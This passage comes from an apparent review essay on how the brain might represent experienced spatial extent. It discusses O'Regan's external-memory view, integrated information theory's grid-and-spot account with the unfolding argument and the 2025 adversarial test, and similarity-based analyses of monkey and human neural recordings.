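Together these results make a detailed panorama very unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a sparse map, because a map with five labelled positions could not combine patterns or record most changes either. Pylyshyn himself cites work by Fred Attneave and Paul Farrar showing that people can point accurately to objects behind them. People therefore keep some record of direction after they look away, which could be a list of directions or a coarse map.

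### The world as an outside memory

In *Solving the "real" mysteries of visual perception*, O'Regan (1992) proposed that the brain can store so little detail because the world serves as an external memory, which people consult by moving their eyes. Someone looking at the cup doesn't need to store the pattern on the lampshade, because they can just glance at it. In his view, the scene feels rich because everything in it is immediately available.

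Ronald Rensink, O'Regan and James Clark later found a result that fits this idea. They alternated a photograph with an altered version, showing each for 240 milliseconds with an 80-millisecond blank screen in between. People had great difficulty finding large changes that are easy to see under normal conditions. A change usually produces a flicker that draws attention to its location, and the blank screen hides that flicker. We'd expect this result if people had no detailed mental copy to check against, but they might also have kept more detail than they managed to compare.

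Even with an outside memory, a person needs some spatial information inside the brain, because looking at the lamp again requires knowing which way to turn. Dreams are harder for O'Regan's view to explain, because a dreamer has no outside scene to consult. He would have to say that dreams contain less detail than they seem to, or that something in the brain stands in for the world. Virsu and Vanni (2001), responding to a later version of his theory, argued that perceptions are activations of memory models of the world, and that movement is necessary only while perception develops.

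Pessoa and colleagues objected to O'Regan's description of the felt richness as a kind of illusion. They argued that the Marilyns seem to be on the wall and are there, and that nobody has the impression of a picture in the head that could turn out to be missing. O'Regan (1998), in *No evidence for neural filling-in*, conceded that vision is perhaps not an illusion but maintained that it is not "pictorial". Dennett replied that he had only meant a mistake people make about their brains, when they assume that seeing hundreds of Marilyns requires storing hundreds of them. Byrne (1998), in *Dennett versus Gibson*, also thought that Pessoa and colleagues had misread Dennett.

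### The missing pink

The most common complaint about Dennett's label is that people *see* the pink and don't just register that it is there. Dennett accepts "I don't just say it seems pink; it really does" as a declaration of sincerity. But he finds no coherent meaning in "I don't just *judge* that it seems pink; it really does", and thinks anyone who does has to explain it.

Thompson (1999), in *Filling-In*, answered the challenge by distinguishing seeing something *as* pink from visually judging *that* it is pink. Illusions seem to support him. A person who knows that the paper is white still sees a pink glow, just as someone who has measured two lines may still see one as longer. Dennett can reply that the experience is a disposition to judge, on the basis of vision, that the paper is pink, and that knowledge can overrule this disposition without removing it. Whether seeing pink is anything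 more than such a disposition remains in dispute, and no experiment described so far would settle it.

However, the complaint applies to a map as much as to a label. A bit-map stores #97 in 2,000 cells, and repeating the number doesn't add the colour. If a label leaves out the pink, so does Lehar's block of elements, unless he adds his further claim that matter itself has some primitive experience. So even if Thompson is right about seeing and judging, that doesn't support a spatial medium, and he and his co-authors reject the rule that would require one.

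### How far to trust introspection

Critics may suspect that Dennett trusts introspection only when it suits his theory. He accepts people's reports about the content of their experience, such as that the spot changed colour, but not their reports about its medium, such as that their experience is spread out point by point.

Dennett can reply that it is easy to confuse a separate record for each point that it is pink with a single record that all the points are pink. Someone with either kind of record will answer "pink" when asked about any point, so introspection can't tell them apart. In his 1998 comment, Dennett went further and said that the data to be explained are people's *beliefs* about their experience. A theory must then explain why someone believes that a region is filled in, whether or not any filling-in took place. Thompson thinks this assumes the point at issue, because it again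 treats experience as a kind of judgement.

Pylyshyn is also more cautious about content. He discusses a report about the Ames room, a distorted room in which people appear to change size as they walk across it. Some married observers said that a stranger changed size but their spouse did not. Their vision may have differed in the two cases, or they may have refused to believe what they saw. He therefore wants other evidence alongside observers' reports, including pointing, reaching and measurable effects of one visual property on another.

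### Who reads the code?

In David Marr's influential theory, the brain constructs descriptions of a scene from the image on the retina. Pessoa and colleagues objected that a code has to mean something to somebody, and asked who reads these descriptions. They preferred to say that the whole animal sees, and that vision serves to guide what it does. Greg Davis and Jon Driver, commenting on their article, replied that Marr's computer programs contain no homunculus, and that attributing sight to the whole animal instead of a little animal in the head doesn't explain how seeing works.

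Romain Brette made a more technical version of the objection in *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019). When neuroscientists say that a neuron encodes a position, they have usually found a rule connecting its activity to positions that they already knew. The rule holds under the conditions of the experiment, but the activity contains no information about those conditions. An experimenter can decode the six tuned units using a list of their preferred columns, but the brain has no such list. Brette argued that it has to build its knowledge from relations between sensory signals and the animal's own actions.

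Dennett and Pylyshyn would have to answer as Lehar did for his replica, by saying that other brain processes use the signal. If the pattern for column 2 regularly sends the hand to the cup, nothing else has to interpret it. This answer removes the need for a homunculus, but it concedes much of Brette's case because it gives up the idea that the pattern carries its meaning by itself. O'Regan has less to concede, since he already holds that seeing consists in using the eyes to explore a scene.

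Maps face the same difficulty, because the brain has no more access to an experimenter's knowledge that a grid cell stands for column 2 than it has to the list of preferences. Brette also held that spikes, the brief electrical pulses of neurons, are first of all events that cause other events, and become symbols only when an observer matches them to a stimulus. On that view, an account of how a brain represents space has to begin with how its parts affect one another.

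## The case that space is a structure of causes within a grid

Integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies each experience with the full set of causes and effects that a system's parts have within the system. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, used the theory to explain extendedness. They agree with Lehar that spatial experience must match a structure in the brain, but they don't look for that structure in the shape of the tissue or in a pattern of active neurons.

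### Four relations between spots

Someone looking at the night sky can pick out a region anywhere in it, from a single star to the whole sky. Haun and Tononi call any such region a *spot*, and argue that the sky feels extended because its spots are related to one another in four ways.

1. *Reflexivity*: every spot overlaps itself.
2. *Connection*: for every spot there is another that partly overlaps it, and the part they share is also a spot.
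3. *Fusion*: for every spot there is another that partly overlaps it, and the two together make up a spot.
4. *Inclusion*: every spot contains another spot or lies inside one.

Haun and Tononi derive more familiar properties from the four relations. The larger spots that contain a spot give its location, much as a street, a town and a country give an address. The distance between two spots is the smallest spot that contains both. The four relations are non-metric, since none of them involves a length or an angle. Haun and Tononi leave out depth, which was central to Lehar's case.

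They also claim that all these spots are present in experience whether or not anyone attends to them. A star that appears in a dark patch of sky appears at a place that was already there. Lehar said something similar about empty space, and the same doubts apply. *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* (Ellia, Hendren and colleagues, 2021) defends the claim with the example of a person watching a dark screen. If two dashed ovals flash up, the person can say where they are and whether they overlap. If dozens flash up at once, the person sees ovals all over the screen but can't say where each one was. Ellia and colleagues think it is a mistake to conclude that the person experienced only the few ovals they could report, because this treats what the person can do with the experience as the experience itself. Dennett could answer that the person's brain registered "ovals all over"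 and nothing more. The example fits both accounts, so the richness of experienced space remains an assumption of the theory.

### From connections to causes

Haun and Tononi model a brain area as a row of eight units, labelled A to H, each either on or off. A unit's chance of being on at the next time step depends on its own state and, more weakly, on those of its immediate neighbours, to which it has lateral connections.

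Applying IIT means checking every possible group of units for causes and effects that its parts don't have separately. To test this for C and D, Haun and Tononi cut the connections between them and put random noise in their place. When both units are off, the chance that both will be off at the next step is 0.996. The cut lowers this chance because each unit now receives noise instead of the other's signal. They measure the loss as *p* × log(*p*/*p*cut), where *p* is the chance before the cut and *p*cut the chance after it. They try every possible cut and keep the one with the smallest loss, which is 0.081 for the pair's effects. The same procedure gives 0.052 for its causes, and the pair's score is the smaller of the two numbers.

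A group that scores above zero is called a *distinction*. A and H don't form a distinction because they are too far apart to share any inputs or outputs, so separating them loses nothing. Of the 255 possible groups, 133 are distinctions when all the units are off.

These distinctions are the proposed counterparts of spots. For example, the causes and effects of the group CDE both concern units C, D and E, so CDE overlaps itself. It also partly overlaps DEF. Their shared part, DE, is a distinction that CDE includes, and their union, CDEF, is a distinction too. Of the 133 distinctions, 117 have this spatial organization in relation to larger distinctions, smaller ones or both. Haun and Tononi compared the row with a network that had the same number of units and connections but nearly random wiring. It had 153 distinctions, and none was fully extended. The spatial organization therefore comes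 from connecting neighbours to neighbours, not just from having many connections.

The match is weaker when part of the row is active. With C, D, E and F switched on, only 75 of the 133 distinctions keep the spatial organization, although nobody reports that the sky becomes less extended when a star appears. Haun and Tononi interpret the change as the bright patch standing out from a structure that remains spatial as a whole.

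The calculation shows that a grid has causes and effects organized roughly as spots are. It doesn't show that this organization feels like anything. That conclusion depends on IIT's general claim that an experience is such a structure.

### A grid and a map that behave alike

Grasso, Haun and Tononi (2021), in *Of maps and grids*, simulated two systems that perform the same spatial task with different connections. Each system has a retina of seven receptors, a middle layer of seven units that serves as its brain, and four muscle units that turn its eye. Each receptor sends its signal to one middle unit, in order, so both middle layers are retinotopic. In the *grid*, neighbouring middle units also have lateral connections. In the *map*, they do not. (This is a narrow use of "map", since many retinotopic maps in the brain do have lateral connections.)

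A middle unit that is on gives itself an input of 1. A lit receptor adds 0.4, and in the grid each active neighbour adds another 0.075. If the total input is *s*, the chance that the unit will be on at the next step is

P = *s*⁵ / (0.63⁵ + *s*⁵)

For an inactive unit whose receptor is lit, *s* is 0.4 and the chance is 0.0102/0.1095, or about 0.09. One active neighbour in the grid raises *s* to 0.475 and the chance to about 0.20.

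| State of the middle unit | Active neighbours | Total input | Chance of being on next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, receptor lit | None, or any number in the map | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| Off, receptor lit | One, in the grid | 0.475 | 0.20 |
| On, receptor dark | None, or any number in the map | 1 | 0.91 |
| On, receptor dark | One, in the grid | 1.075 | 0.94 |

At these rates, an inactive unit takes about eleven steps on average to switch on with no active neighbours, and about five if one neighbour stays active. Grid units are also slower to switch off after the dot moves on.

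These differences hardly affect what the systems do. A dot to one side of the central receptor activates the muscles unevenly, and the eye turns until the dot is in the centre. Both systems usually centre the dot within 50 steps, even when it starts at the edge of view. Both can also follow a moving dot if it moves less than one receptor's width per step on average.

Grasso and colleagues then studied the two systems as neuroscientists study brains. They looked at encoding, or how the stimulus affects the units. In both systems, when a receptor is on, its middle unit has about a 0.5 chance of being on one step later. (This is higher than 0.09 because it includes times when the unit was already on.) Decoding also matches, since in both systems, when a middle unit is on, there is about a 0.85 chance that its receptor was on one step earlier. In 10,000 runs with a wandering dot, the functions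 relating the receptors to the muscles had a correlation of 0.97 between the two systems. The tuning curves, which show where the dot is likely to be when the muscles are in a given state, were almost identical.

But the two middle layers have very different causal structures. The grid forms a single structure with 79 distinctions. The map splits into seven separate units with one distinction each, because nothing connects them. Grasso and colleagues conclude that the grid's structure can account for extended space and that the map cannot have any spatial experience.

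They also conclude that encoding, decoding and tuning analyses can't reveal this difference. If they are right, the same limit applies to probes trained on artificial networks. An experimenter could still tell the two systems apart by switching on one middle unit and checking whether its neighbour became easier to activate. That would reveal the lateral connections but not whether they matter to experience.

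### Neither a picture nor a code

The seven-unit map is an explicit spatial map, but according to IIT, that isn't enough for spatial experience. The grid doesn't need to display anything, because its units can affect one another even when they are all off. This is how Haun and Tononi explain why a completely dark sky feels extended. They distinguish an *inactive* neuron, which isn't firing but could, from an *inactivated* one, which can't fire. They predict that disabling the lateral connections in the visual cortex would make experienced space disappear, even if the neurons kept firing.

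Proponents of IIT reject codes for a different reason. Haun and Tononi point out that a researcher can decode positions from the retina, or from the sensor of a digital camera, as well as from the cortex. In their view, the spatial meaning is in the researcher's mind. They hold that experience depends on how the units affect one another, which requires no interpreter.

Haun and Tononi reject the wiring itself as the structure that matches experience because it has too few parts. The row has eight units and 22 connections, including each unit's connection to itself, but experience seems to contain a vast number of spots and relations. The 133 distinctions, with 7,976 relations between pairs of them, come closer. However, the wiring, the activation rule and the current state determine all of these. The demand for a separate counterpart to each spot therefore resembles Lehar's demand for a value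 at each point, and needs a similar defence. The difference is that the brain doesn't have to store the distinctions anywhere, because they are facts about what its units can do.

Grasso and colleagues predict from this that if someone scrambled the connections from the receptors to the grid, and rearranged those from the grid to the muscles to compensate, the eye would follow a moving dot almost as well as before. But the dot would seem to jump from place to place, because it would activate units scattered around the grid. In the scrambled grid of squared paper, rewiring the cells to their old neighbours restored the original behaviour. Here the lateral connections stay in place, and only the inputs and outputs change.

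Evidence from brains gives this view some support. Many visual areas of the cortex have dense lateral connections, and damage to them can remove part of experienced space. The pretectal nuclei, which help control the eyes, have few or no lateral connections between their main neurons, and researchers generally think these nuclei work unconsciously. But Haun and Tononi note that the superior colliculus, which lies outside the cortex, also has a grid-like organization. Grid-like wiring therefore can't be the only criterion. IIT also requires the grid to belong to the set of units with the highest *integrated information*, a measure of how much the set as a whole does beyond what its parts do separately.

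Haun and Tononi also cite an experiment they ran with a colleague, which aimed to change lateral connections in people. They repeatedly flashed two points together, at positions whose cortical neurons have lateral connections. Afterwards, points further apart looked closer together than before. Stronger lateral connections might have contracted experienced space, as IIT predicts. They might also have changed the signals people use to judge distance, in which case a purely functional account would explain the result equally well.

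### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argue that no experiment could support a theory of this kind. Their argument concerns *recurrent* networks, in which signals can loop, and *feedforward* networks, in which signals only move forward. IIT implies that a feedforward network has no integrated information and so no experience. The argument has four premises.

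1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in research on consciousness these depend on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there are feedforward systems that produce the same outputs from the same inputs.
3. Measurements that don't look inside the systems can't distinguish two systems with the same inputs and outputs.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

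Suppose a person's reports support IIT. A feedforward system could give the same reports, even though, according to IIT, it has no experience. If the system's reports count as evidence, IIT is false. If they don't, Doerig and colleagues argue, the only reason for dismissing them is IIT itself, so no experiment could test the theory. They conclude that such theories are "either false or outside the realm of science."

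Defenders of IIT accept the second premise. In *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi had already described a recurrent system and a feedforward one that behave identically over at least four time steps. The feedforward system replaces the loops with chains of extra units that pass on earlier states. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the 2023 version of the theory, an unconscious system could in principle perform any behaviour that a conscious one can.

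The obvious reply challenges the fourth premise. Researchers can start with awake people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, and find which structures in their brains go with which experiences. They can then apply what they learn to systems whose reports are less trustworthy. Science often extends explanations from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. But human brains have both the causal structure and the functions, so studying them may not show which matters for experience.

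*When philosophical nuance matters* (2023) points out that the two sides may disagree less about function than it seems. IIT allows different materials to support the same experience, as long as their parts interact in the right way. Those interactions are functions too if the system is described in enough detail. The critics consider function at a coarser level, counting only the inputs and outputs of the whole system.

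The second premise also faces a practical objection. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022) notes that replacing a human brain with a feedforward equivalent, even for a few hundred milliseconds, might take more than astronomical resources, and that the replacement would tend to behave differently if someone interfered with its parts. This makes a feedforward human very unlikely, but it doesn't answer an argument about what is possible in principle. The grid and the map raise a similar problem with only seven middle units each, although they aren't a strict example of unfolding because both have units connected to themselves.

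Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, further objected that if experience can change while everything measurable stays the same, then experience has no effect on what people say about it. Suppose someone scrambled a person's visual cortex in the same way as the grid and rearranged all the outputs to match. The person would see the dot jump about but would say that it moved smoothly. Haun and Tononi arrived at their four relations by introspection, and this person would describe the same four relations. Defenders can reply that each of us knows our own experience directly, without relying on a report, but they still have to put the four relations into words before anyone can use them as evidence, and the theory leaves it unclear why those words should be accurate.

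### What the theory says about digital computers

According to IIT, a computer running a detailed simulation of the grid would not have the grid's experience. *Consciousness* (2014), by Tononi and Christof Koch, compares this with a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. Under IIT, experience depends on how the computer's physical parts, such as its transistors, affect one another. Because each part of a digital circuit has only a few inputs and outputs, Tononi and Koch suspect that the computer would divide into many tiny systems, each with very little integrated information and lasting about one tick of its clock.

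The software doesn't change this verdict. A program may give two simulated units a lateral connection, but in the machine that connection is a number in memory that the processor fetches when needed. IIT 4.0 extends the verdict to programs with human-level general intelligence, which might do everything people do but experience nothing, or at least nothing like what people experience. By this standard, neither version of Grasso and colleagues' simulation had spatial experience, and their calculation describes a physical grid with the connections they simulated.

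IIT does not require living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical parts had a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain. A chip with physical lateral connections between its units could therefore differ in consciousness from an ordinary processor running the same network. The emphasis on physical causes also separates IIT from Lehar's functional isomorphism, in which memory cells count as neighbours if the program treats them as neighbours.

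Critics find it harder to accept the opposite implication, that a grid of connected logic gates could be conscious while doing nothing. *Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* (2024) recounts that a group of researchers called IIT pseudoscience partly for this reason. Defenders can't easily drop the implication, because it follows from the same reasoning that explains why an empty dark sky feels extended.

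### The 2025 test

IIT's most prominent experimental test appeared in *Nature* in 2025. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, by Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, compared IIT with global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when networks that include the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcast it widely. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers scanned the brains of 120 participants, took magnetic recordings from outside the head in 102, and used electrodes inside the head in 34.

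IIT's supporters expected the back of the cortex to contain the information about what people saw, and the results fitted this. In the electrode recordings, a decoder trained on activity there could distinguish faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy, and adding activity from the prefrontal cortex didn't improve decoding.

IIT's second prediction was that the activity would last as long as the experience. The prediction met the agreed criteria, although activity at only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the image was shown. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, even when the face stayed in view longer.

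The third prediction failed. Early visual areas should have stayed synchronized with areas that respond to faces or objects for as long as people saw the image, but the researchers found only brief synchronization, mostly at lower frequencies than predicted. Ferrante and colleagues regard this as the most direct challenge to IIT, but note that they had few electrodes in early visual areas. The rival theory also failed an important test, because no prefrontal electrode showed the predicted bursts of activity both when an image appeared and when it disappeared.

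The study did not directly test IIT's mathematical core or its account of extendedness. It examined activity and synchronization between brain areas, while Haun and Tononi's account depends on lateral connections within them. They say these connections support experienced space whether or not they carry activity. If so, missing synchronization is weak evidence about spatial extendedness, although IIT's supporters had agreed beforehand that it would count against the theory. To test the spatial account directly, researchers would have to alter lateral connections without changing the neurons' activity, then ask people whether the space they see has changed.

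## The case that space lies in similarities between neural responses

Haun and Tononi trace experienced space to lateral connections between neighbouring neurons. Other researchers ignore both the connections and the positions of the neurons. They record how a population of neurons responds to something at one location, then at another, and calculate how similar the two responses are. If nearby locations produce similar responses and distant ones produce dissimilar responses, they say the population represents space, even if its neurons are scattered at random.

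### From shapes to locations

The idea behind this, second-order isomorphism, comes from a 1970 study by Shepard and Chipman. They asked people to rank pairs of US states by how similar their shapes were, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines. The two rankings were much the same. Whatever form people's memories of the shapes took, the similarities between those memories closely matched the similarities between the outlines.

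In the 1990s the vision researcher Shimon Edelman turned this into a theory of how people recognize shapes. He proposed that the visual system contains units that each respond most strongly to one reference shape, and more weakly to shapes that differ more from it. The brain could then represent an unfamiliar animal by how strongly it activates the units for a horse, a dog and a camel, without reconstructing the animal's geometry.

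Edelman also pointed out that responses can preserve more or less of the structure of what they represent. At a minimum, different things produce different responses. More faithful responses also preserve each thing's nearest neighbour, and the most faithful preserve the complete rank order of similarities. He was writing about shapes, but brain areas also differ in how much of the similarity structure between locations they preserve.

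### Multidimensional scaling

Non-metric multidimensional scaling builds a spatial arrangement from rank order alone. The version below also uses the sizes of the differences between responses.

Suppose an object can appear at three equally spaced locations, and we record two neurons. At location 1 they fire 8 and 2 times per second, which we write as (8, 2). Their firing rates are (5, 5) at location 2 and (2, 8) at location 3.

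1. Calculate the difference between each pair of responses with the Pythagorean theorem. For locations 1 and 2 it is √((8 − 5)² + (2 − 5)²), or about 4.2.
2. Place one point for each location so that the distances between the points match these differences as closely as possible, in as few dimensions as possible.
3. Shift, turn, flip and resize the whole arrangement until it fits the real locations as well as it can. This is called a *Procrustes transform*.
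4. Measure the mismatch that remains.

Now suppose that the neurons respond to location 3 at (4, 6) instead.

| Pair of locations | Difference if location 3 gives (2, 8) | Difference if location 3 gives (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 and 3 | 8.5 | 5.7 |

In the first case, the points fall on a line at 0, 4.2 and 8.5, which recovers the equal spacing. In the second, they fall at 0, 4.2 and 5.7, in the right order but with the first gap about three times the second. Even when these points are shifted and resized to fit the true locations of 1, 2 and 3 as well as possible, they land at about 0.9, 2.3 and 2.8.

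The neurons in the second case haven't lost any information about location, since (4, 6) still occurs only at location 3. Someone with a list of which response goes with which place would make no mistakes. But the differences between responses no longer match distances in the world.

The method is the same with real recordings, but each response is a list of dozens of numbers. Unlike the weighted average that recovered the cup's column from six tuned units, this method doesn't require knowing what any neuron is tuned to. The experimenter still has to know which location each response came from, and uses the true locations to rotate and flip the result.

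### Two areas of the monkey brain

*Recovering stimulus locations using populations of eye-position modulated neurons* (Sereno, Sereno and Lehky, 2014) applied this method to two areas of the monkey cortex. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) belongs to the dorsal stream, a set of areas that researchers associate with location and the control of action. The anterior inferotemporal cortex (AIT) belongs to the ventral stream, which they associate with recognizing objects.

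Two macaques looked at a central spot until a shape appeared at one of eight places on a circle around it. They then moved their eyes to the shape. Sereno and colleagues analysed the firing of neurons during a 175-millisecond period after this movement, when the monkey was looking straight at the shape. The image on the retina was the same wherever the shape was, and only the angle of the eyes differed. A neuron whose firing changed with that angle therefore carried information about where the shape was relative to the head.

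They recorded 73 neurons in LIP and 80 in AIT, one at a time. Eye angle significantly affected 56 of the LIP neurons and 33 of the AIT neurons. For the main analysis they used 34 neurons from LIP and 33 from AIT. They estimated how each would respond at 32 positions, on four rings 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees from the centre.

The mismatch score, called *stress*, is 0 for a perfect fit, and scores below 0.1 conventionally count as accurate. LIP scored 0.17 and AIT 0.53. The points recovered from AIT mostly had the right neighbours but the wrong spacing, and they bunched towards the centre. Sereno and colleagues suggest that LIP represents space metrically because reaching and looking require accurate distances. They suggest that AIT may instead use categories such as "left of" or "above", which could be enough for recognizing a scene.

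LIP was more metric than AIT, but it also fell short of the conventional standard for accuracy. The analysis of 32 positions also has a weakness, because the researchers had tested each neuron on only one ring and had to estimate its responses on the others. The AIT neurons had mostly been tested closer to the centre than the LIP neurons, and none of the AIT neurons in the analysis had been tested as far out as 8 degrees. As a check, the researchers pooled neurons tested at similar distances and treated them as sharing a single ring. LIP scored 0.18 and AIT 0.41. This supports the difference between the areas, but a single ring can't show how well either area preserves distance from the centre.

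Sereno and Lehky (2011), in *Population Coding of Visual Space*, found the same contrast for a second kind of location, the position of the image on the retina while the eyes stay still. Han and Sereno (2024), in *Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective*, summarize both sets of results by describing the space in LIP as metric and the space in AIT as only topologically correct, meaning that AIT preserves relations such as "next to" but not distances.

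However, a distorted map is not the same thing as a set of "left of" statements. Lehky, Sereno and Sereno (2016), in *Characteristics of Eye-Position Gain Field Populations Determine Geometry of Visual Space*, approximated the distortion in AIT with the formula

*r*′ = 0.143 × *r*^1.8

where *r* is the real distance from the centre and *r*′ the recovered one. The rings at 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees end up at about 0.5, 1.7, 3.6 and 6.0. A reader that knew the formula could undo the distortion exactly. Describing AIT as categorical therefore goes beyond the data, which show that its similarities distort distance but not that it has discarded distance.

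### Which neurons give an accurate space

A neuron's *gain field* describes how its response changes with the angle of the eyes. Lehky and colleagues simulated populations of neurons with gain fields of five general shapes, from tilted planes to saddles. With 10,000 varied neurons, every shape gave a nearly perfect reconstruction. Accuracy depended on how varied the gain fields were. Giving them all similar orientations shrank the recovered space in one direction, and centring planar gain fields on almost the same point made the rings collapse onto one another.

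To find out what could make AIT differ from LIP, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them, to search for populations of 500 neurons whose response similarities reproduced each area's map. The populations that reproduced AIT's map had gain fields that changed over shorter distances and stayed closer to the centre of gaze than those that reproduced LIP's. This is still a prediction about real neurons, because nobody had measured enough gain fields in enough detail to check it, and other populations might produce the same maps.

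Lehky and colleagues couldn't reproduce the AIT map by setting the parameters by hand, and they took this as a sign that the distortion serves some purpose. This is weak evidence, because they easily produced other distorted maps by reducing the variety of the gain fields, and any particular distortion may be hard to reproduce without a parameter search.

Their models also link broad tuning to an accurate representation of space, even though a single neuron that responds over a wide area poorly indicates where something is. In *Population Coding of Visual Space*, a companion modelling paper to the study of retinal location, Lehky and Sereno (2011) had reached the same conclusion about receptive fields, the regions of the visual field in which a stimulus affects a neuron.

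The squared paper shows why. Suppose there is one unit for each of the ten columns, and each responds only to a dot in its own column. These units identify every column perfectly, but the response pattern for column 2 has no overlap with the pattern for column 3 or column 9, so the similarity between two patterns doesn't indicate how far apart their columns are. The six broadly tuned units avoid this problem because their patterns overlap more for nearby columns.

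### A good map with poor similarities

Early visual cortex has small receptive fields and includes the primary visual cortex, which has a detailed retinotopic map. Roth (2016), in *Functional MRI Representational Similarity Analysis Reveals a Dissociation*, tested whether similarities between neural responses in early visual cortex preserve distance as well as the region's layout does.

Roth showed fourteen people short clips of a hand using a tool at 49 locations in a seven-by-seven grid, while they kept their eyes on a central square. Roth recorded activity in cubes of brain tissue three millimetres wide using functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. This gave a pattern of activity in each brain region for every location. Roth then compared the differences between patterns with the physical distances between the locations.

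Roth and a colleague had earlier found that activity in early visual cortex was the best guide to whether two stimuli were in the same place. But of the four regions in the 2016 study, early visual cortex was the worst at preserving distance. The posterior intraparietal sulcus, which is in the same general part of the brain as LIP, was the best. Subtracting one location's pattern from another's gave a similar result for direction, with an accurate arrangement in the parietal region and a warped one in early visual cortex.

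The patterns in early visual cortex became less similar as locations moved apart, but only up to about 8 degrees. Beyond that, they became more similar again, and multidimensional scaling put some locations between the wrong neighbours. The similarities between patterns in this region therefore don't reliably preserve the order of locations or the distances between them.

Roth explained the rise and fall with a simple model. Two locations very far apart are usually both near the edge of the display, where there are fewer receptive fields. Most of the modelled fields respond to neither location, which makes the two response patterns more alike. The misplaced neighbours appeared in the model only when Roth gave each receptive field a surrounding zone that suppresses its response.

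So a brain area can have an orderly layout without having orderly similarities. Someone who thinks space lies in the layout will see early visual cortex as a prime candidate for representing it, while someone who thinks space lies in similarities will prefer the parietal region.

But the result also depends on comparing all 49 locations directly. In early visual cortex, differences between patterns grow with distance over short ranges, so a system reading these patterns might estimate a long distance by adding up short steps and recover much of the distance information that direct comparison loses. Roth's measurements cover only stimuli centred within 9.2 degrees of the centre of gaze, and the similarities in the parietal region might also stop tracking distance over longer ranges.

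### What similarities leave out

Multidimensional scaling recovers distances between locations but not which side is which, because a mirror image has the same distances. If similarities between the population's responses put the cup four columns from the lamp, the cup could equally be on the left or the right. Sereno and colleagues resolved this by flipping their results to match the locations they already knew, as did Roth, but a brain that had only the similarities couldn't do this.

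Similarities between neural responses don't even determine whether the responses represent space. The responses (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8) could come from three evenly spaced locations or three evenly spaced musical notes.

Edelman's theory has a partial reply, because each of his units responds to something in particular. The causes of the responses determine what they represent, and the similarities between the responses represent how those things are related. For location, a connection to movement would also help. If the pattern for the cup regularly turns the eyes to the left, that connection determines which side the pattern represents the cup as being on. Both replies are reasonable, but they make similarity only part of an account of spatial representation. The other part is how the neurons connect to the world and to the muscles.

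Both studies also presented only one stimulus at a time, so they compared a response to something on the left with a separate response to something on the right. But a person looking at the table has one response to the cup and the lamp together. Roth acknowledged this limitation and explained that nobody yet knew how responses to simultaneous stimuli combine in each cube of tissue. The six tuned units illustrated one possible problem, because their combined response to two dots had an average position on the bare table between the dots.

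### Who compares the responses?

The researchers calculated these similarities from responses recorded at different times, and in the monkeys they recorded the neurons one at a time. But a brain area is in only one state at any moment, so critics can object that the similarity between that state and states at other times makes no difference to what the brain does.

The best reply is that similarities have effects even if nothing calculates or stores them, because similar patterns tend to have similar effects on whatever receives them. Suppose a third neuron receives signals from the two in the example, with a connection of strength 8 from the first and 2 from the second. Its input is 8 × 8 + 2 × 2 = 68 at location 1, 50 at location 2 and 32 at location 3. The input falls by 18 at each step, so the locations are evenly spaced in their effect on the third neuron. If the responses at location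 3 are instead (4, 6), the inputs are 68, 50 and 44. The second step is now a third as large as the first, which is the same distortion that multidimensional scaling revealed.

*Second order isomorphism* also attributes the difficulty to thinking of representations as static. It proposes that some units actively operate on relations, and that a collection of them could draw analogies. The paper says that neural circuits that might do this exist, but their existence isn't evidence that LIP or any other area uses them to represent distance.

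The third neuron also shows that the relevant similarity is the one measured by the brain's own connections. Sereno and colleagues and Roth both compared responses by their correlation, which ignores an overall rise in activity. If every neuron in a population doubles its firing, the correlation stays the same, but the input to the third neuron doubles. Different measures of similarity can therefore give different spaces, and which measure is right depends on how later areas use the signals. Neither study tested this. A direct test would alter the similarities in a parietal area while keeping every location distinguishable, then check whether judgements of distance changed to match.

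The similarities may not be stable either. In Sereno and Lehky (2018), *Attention Effects on Neural Population Representations for Shape and Location*, monkeys performed identical tasks while attending either to a shape or to its location. The change of attention warped the pattern of similarities in AIT but not in LIP. If experienced space depended on similarities in AIT, we might expect it to warp too whenever attention shifted. This is another reason to prefer LIP as a candidate for a stable representation of space.

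### Quality spaces and an indicator for AI

Some philosophers use similarity to explain experience itself. In David Rosenthal's quality-space theory, a sensory quality is determined by its place in an ordering, called a *quality space*, which is based on which stimuli a creature can tell apart. Orange, for example, lies between red and yellow. Rosenthal holds that states with these qualities can also occur unconsciously, so for him a quality space explains what an experience is like but not why there is an experience at all. He thinks a state becomes conscious when the person is aware of being in it.

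This works more easily for colour than for extendedness, because a uniform patch has only one colour but a person sees many locations at once. An ordering of locations can explain how the cup's place differs from the lamp's, but it doesn't yet explain why both seem to belong to one continuous expanse. Haun and Tononi at least try to explain this, using overlapping spots.

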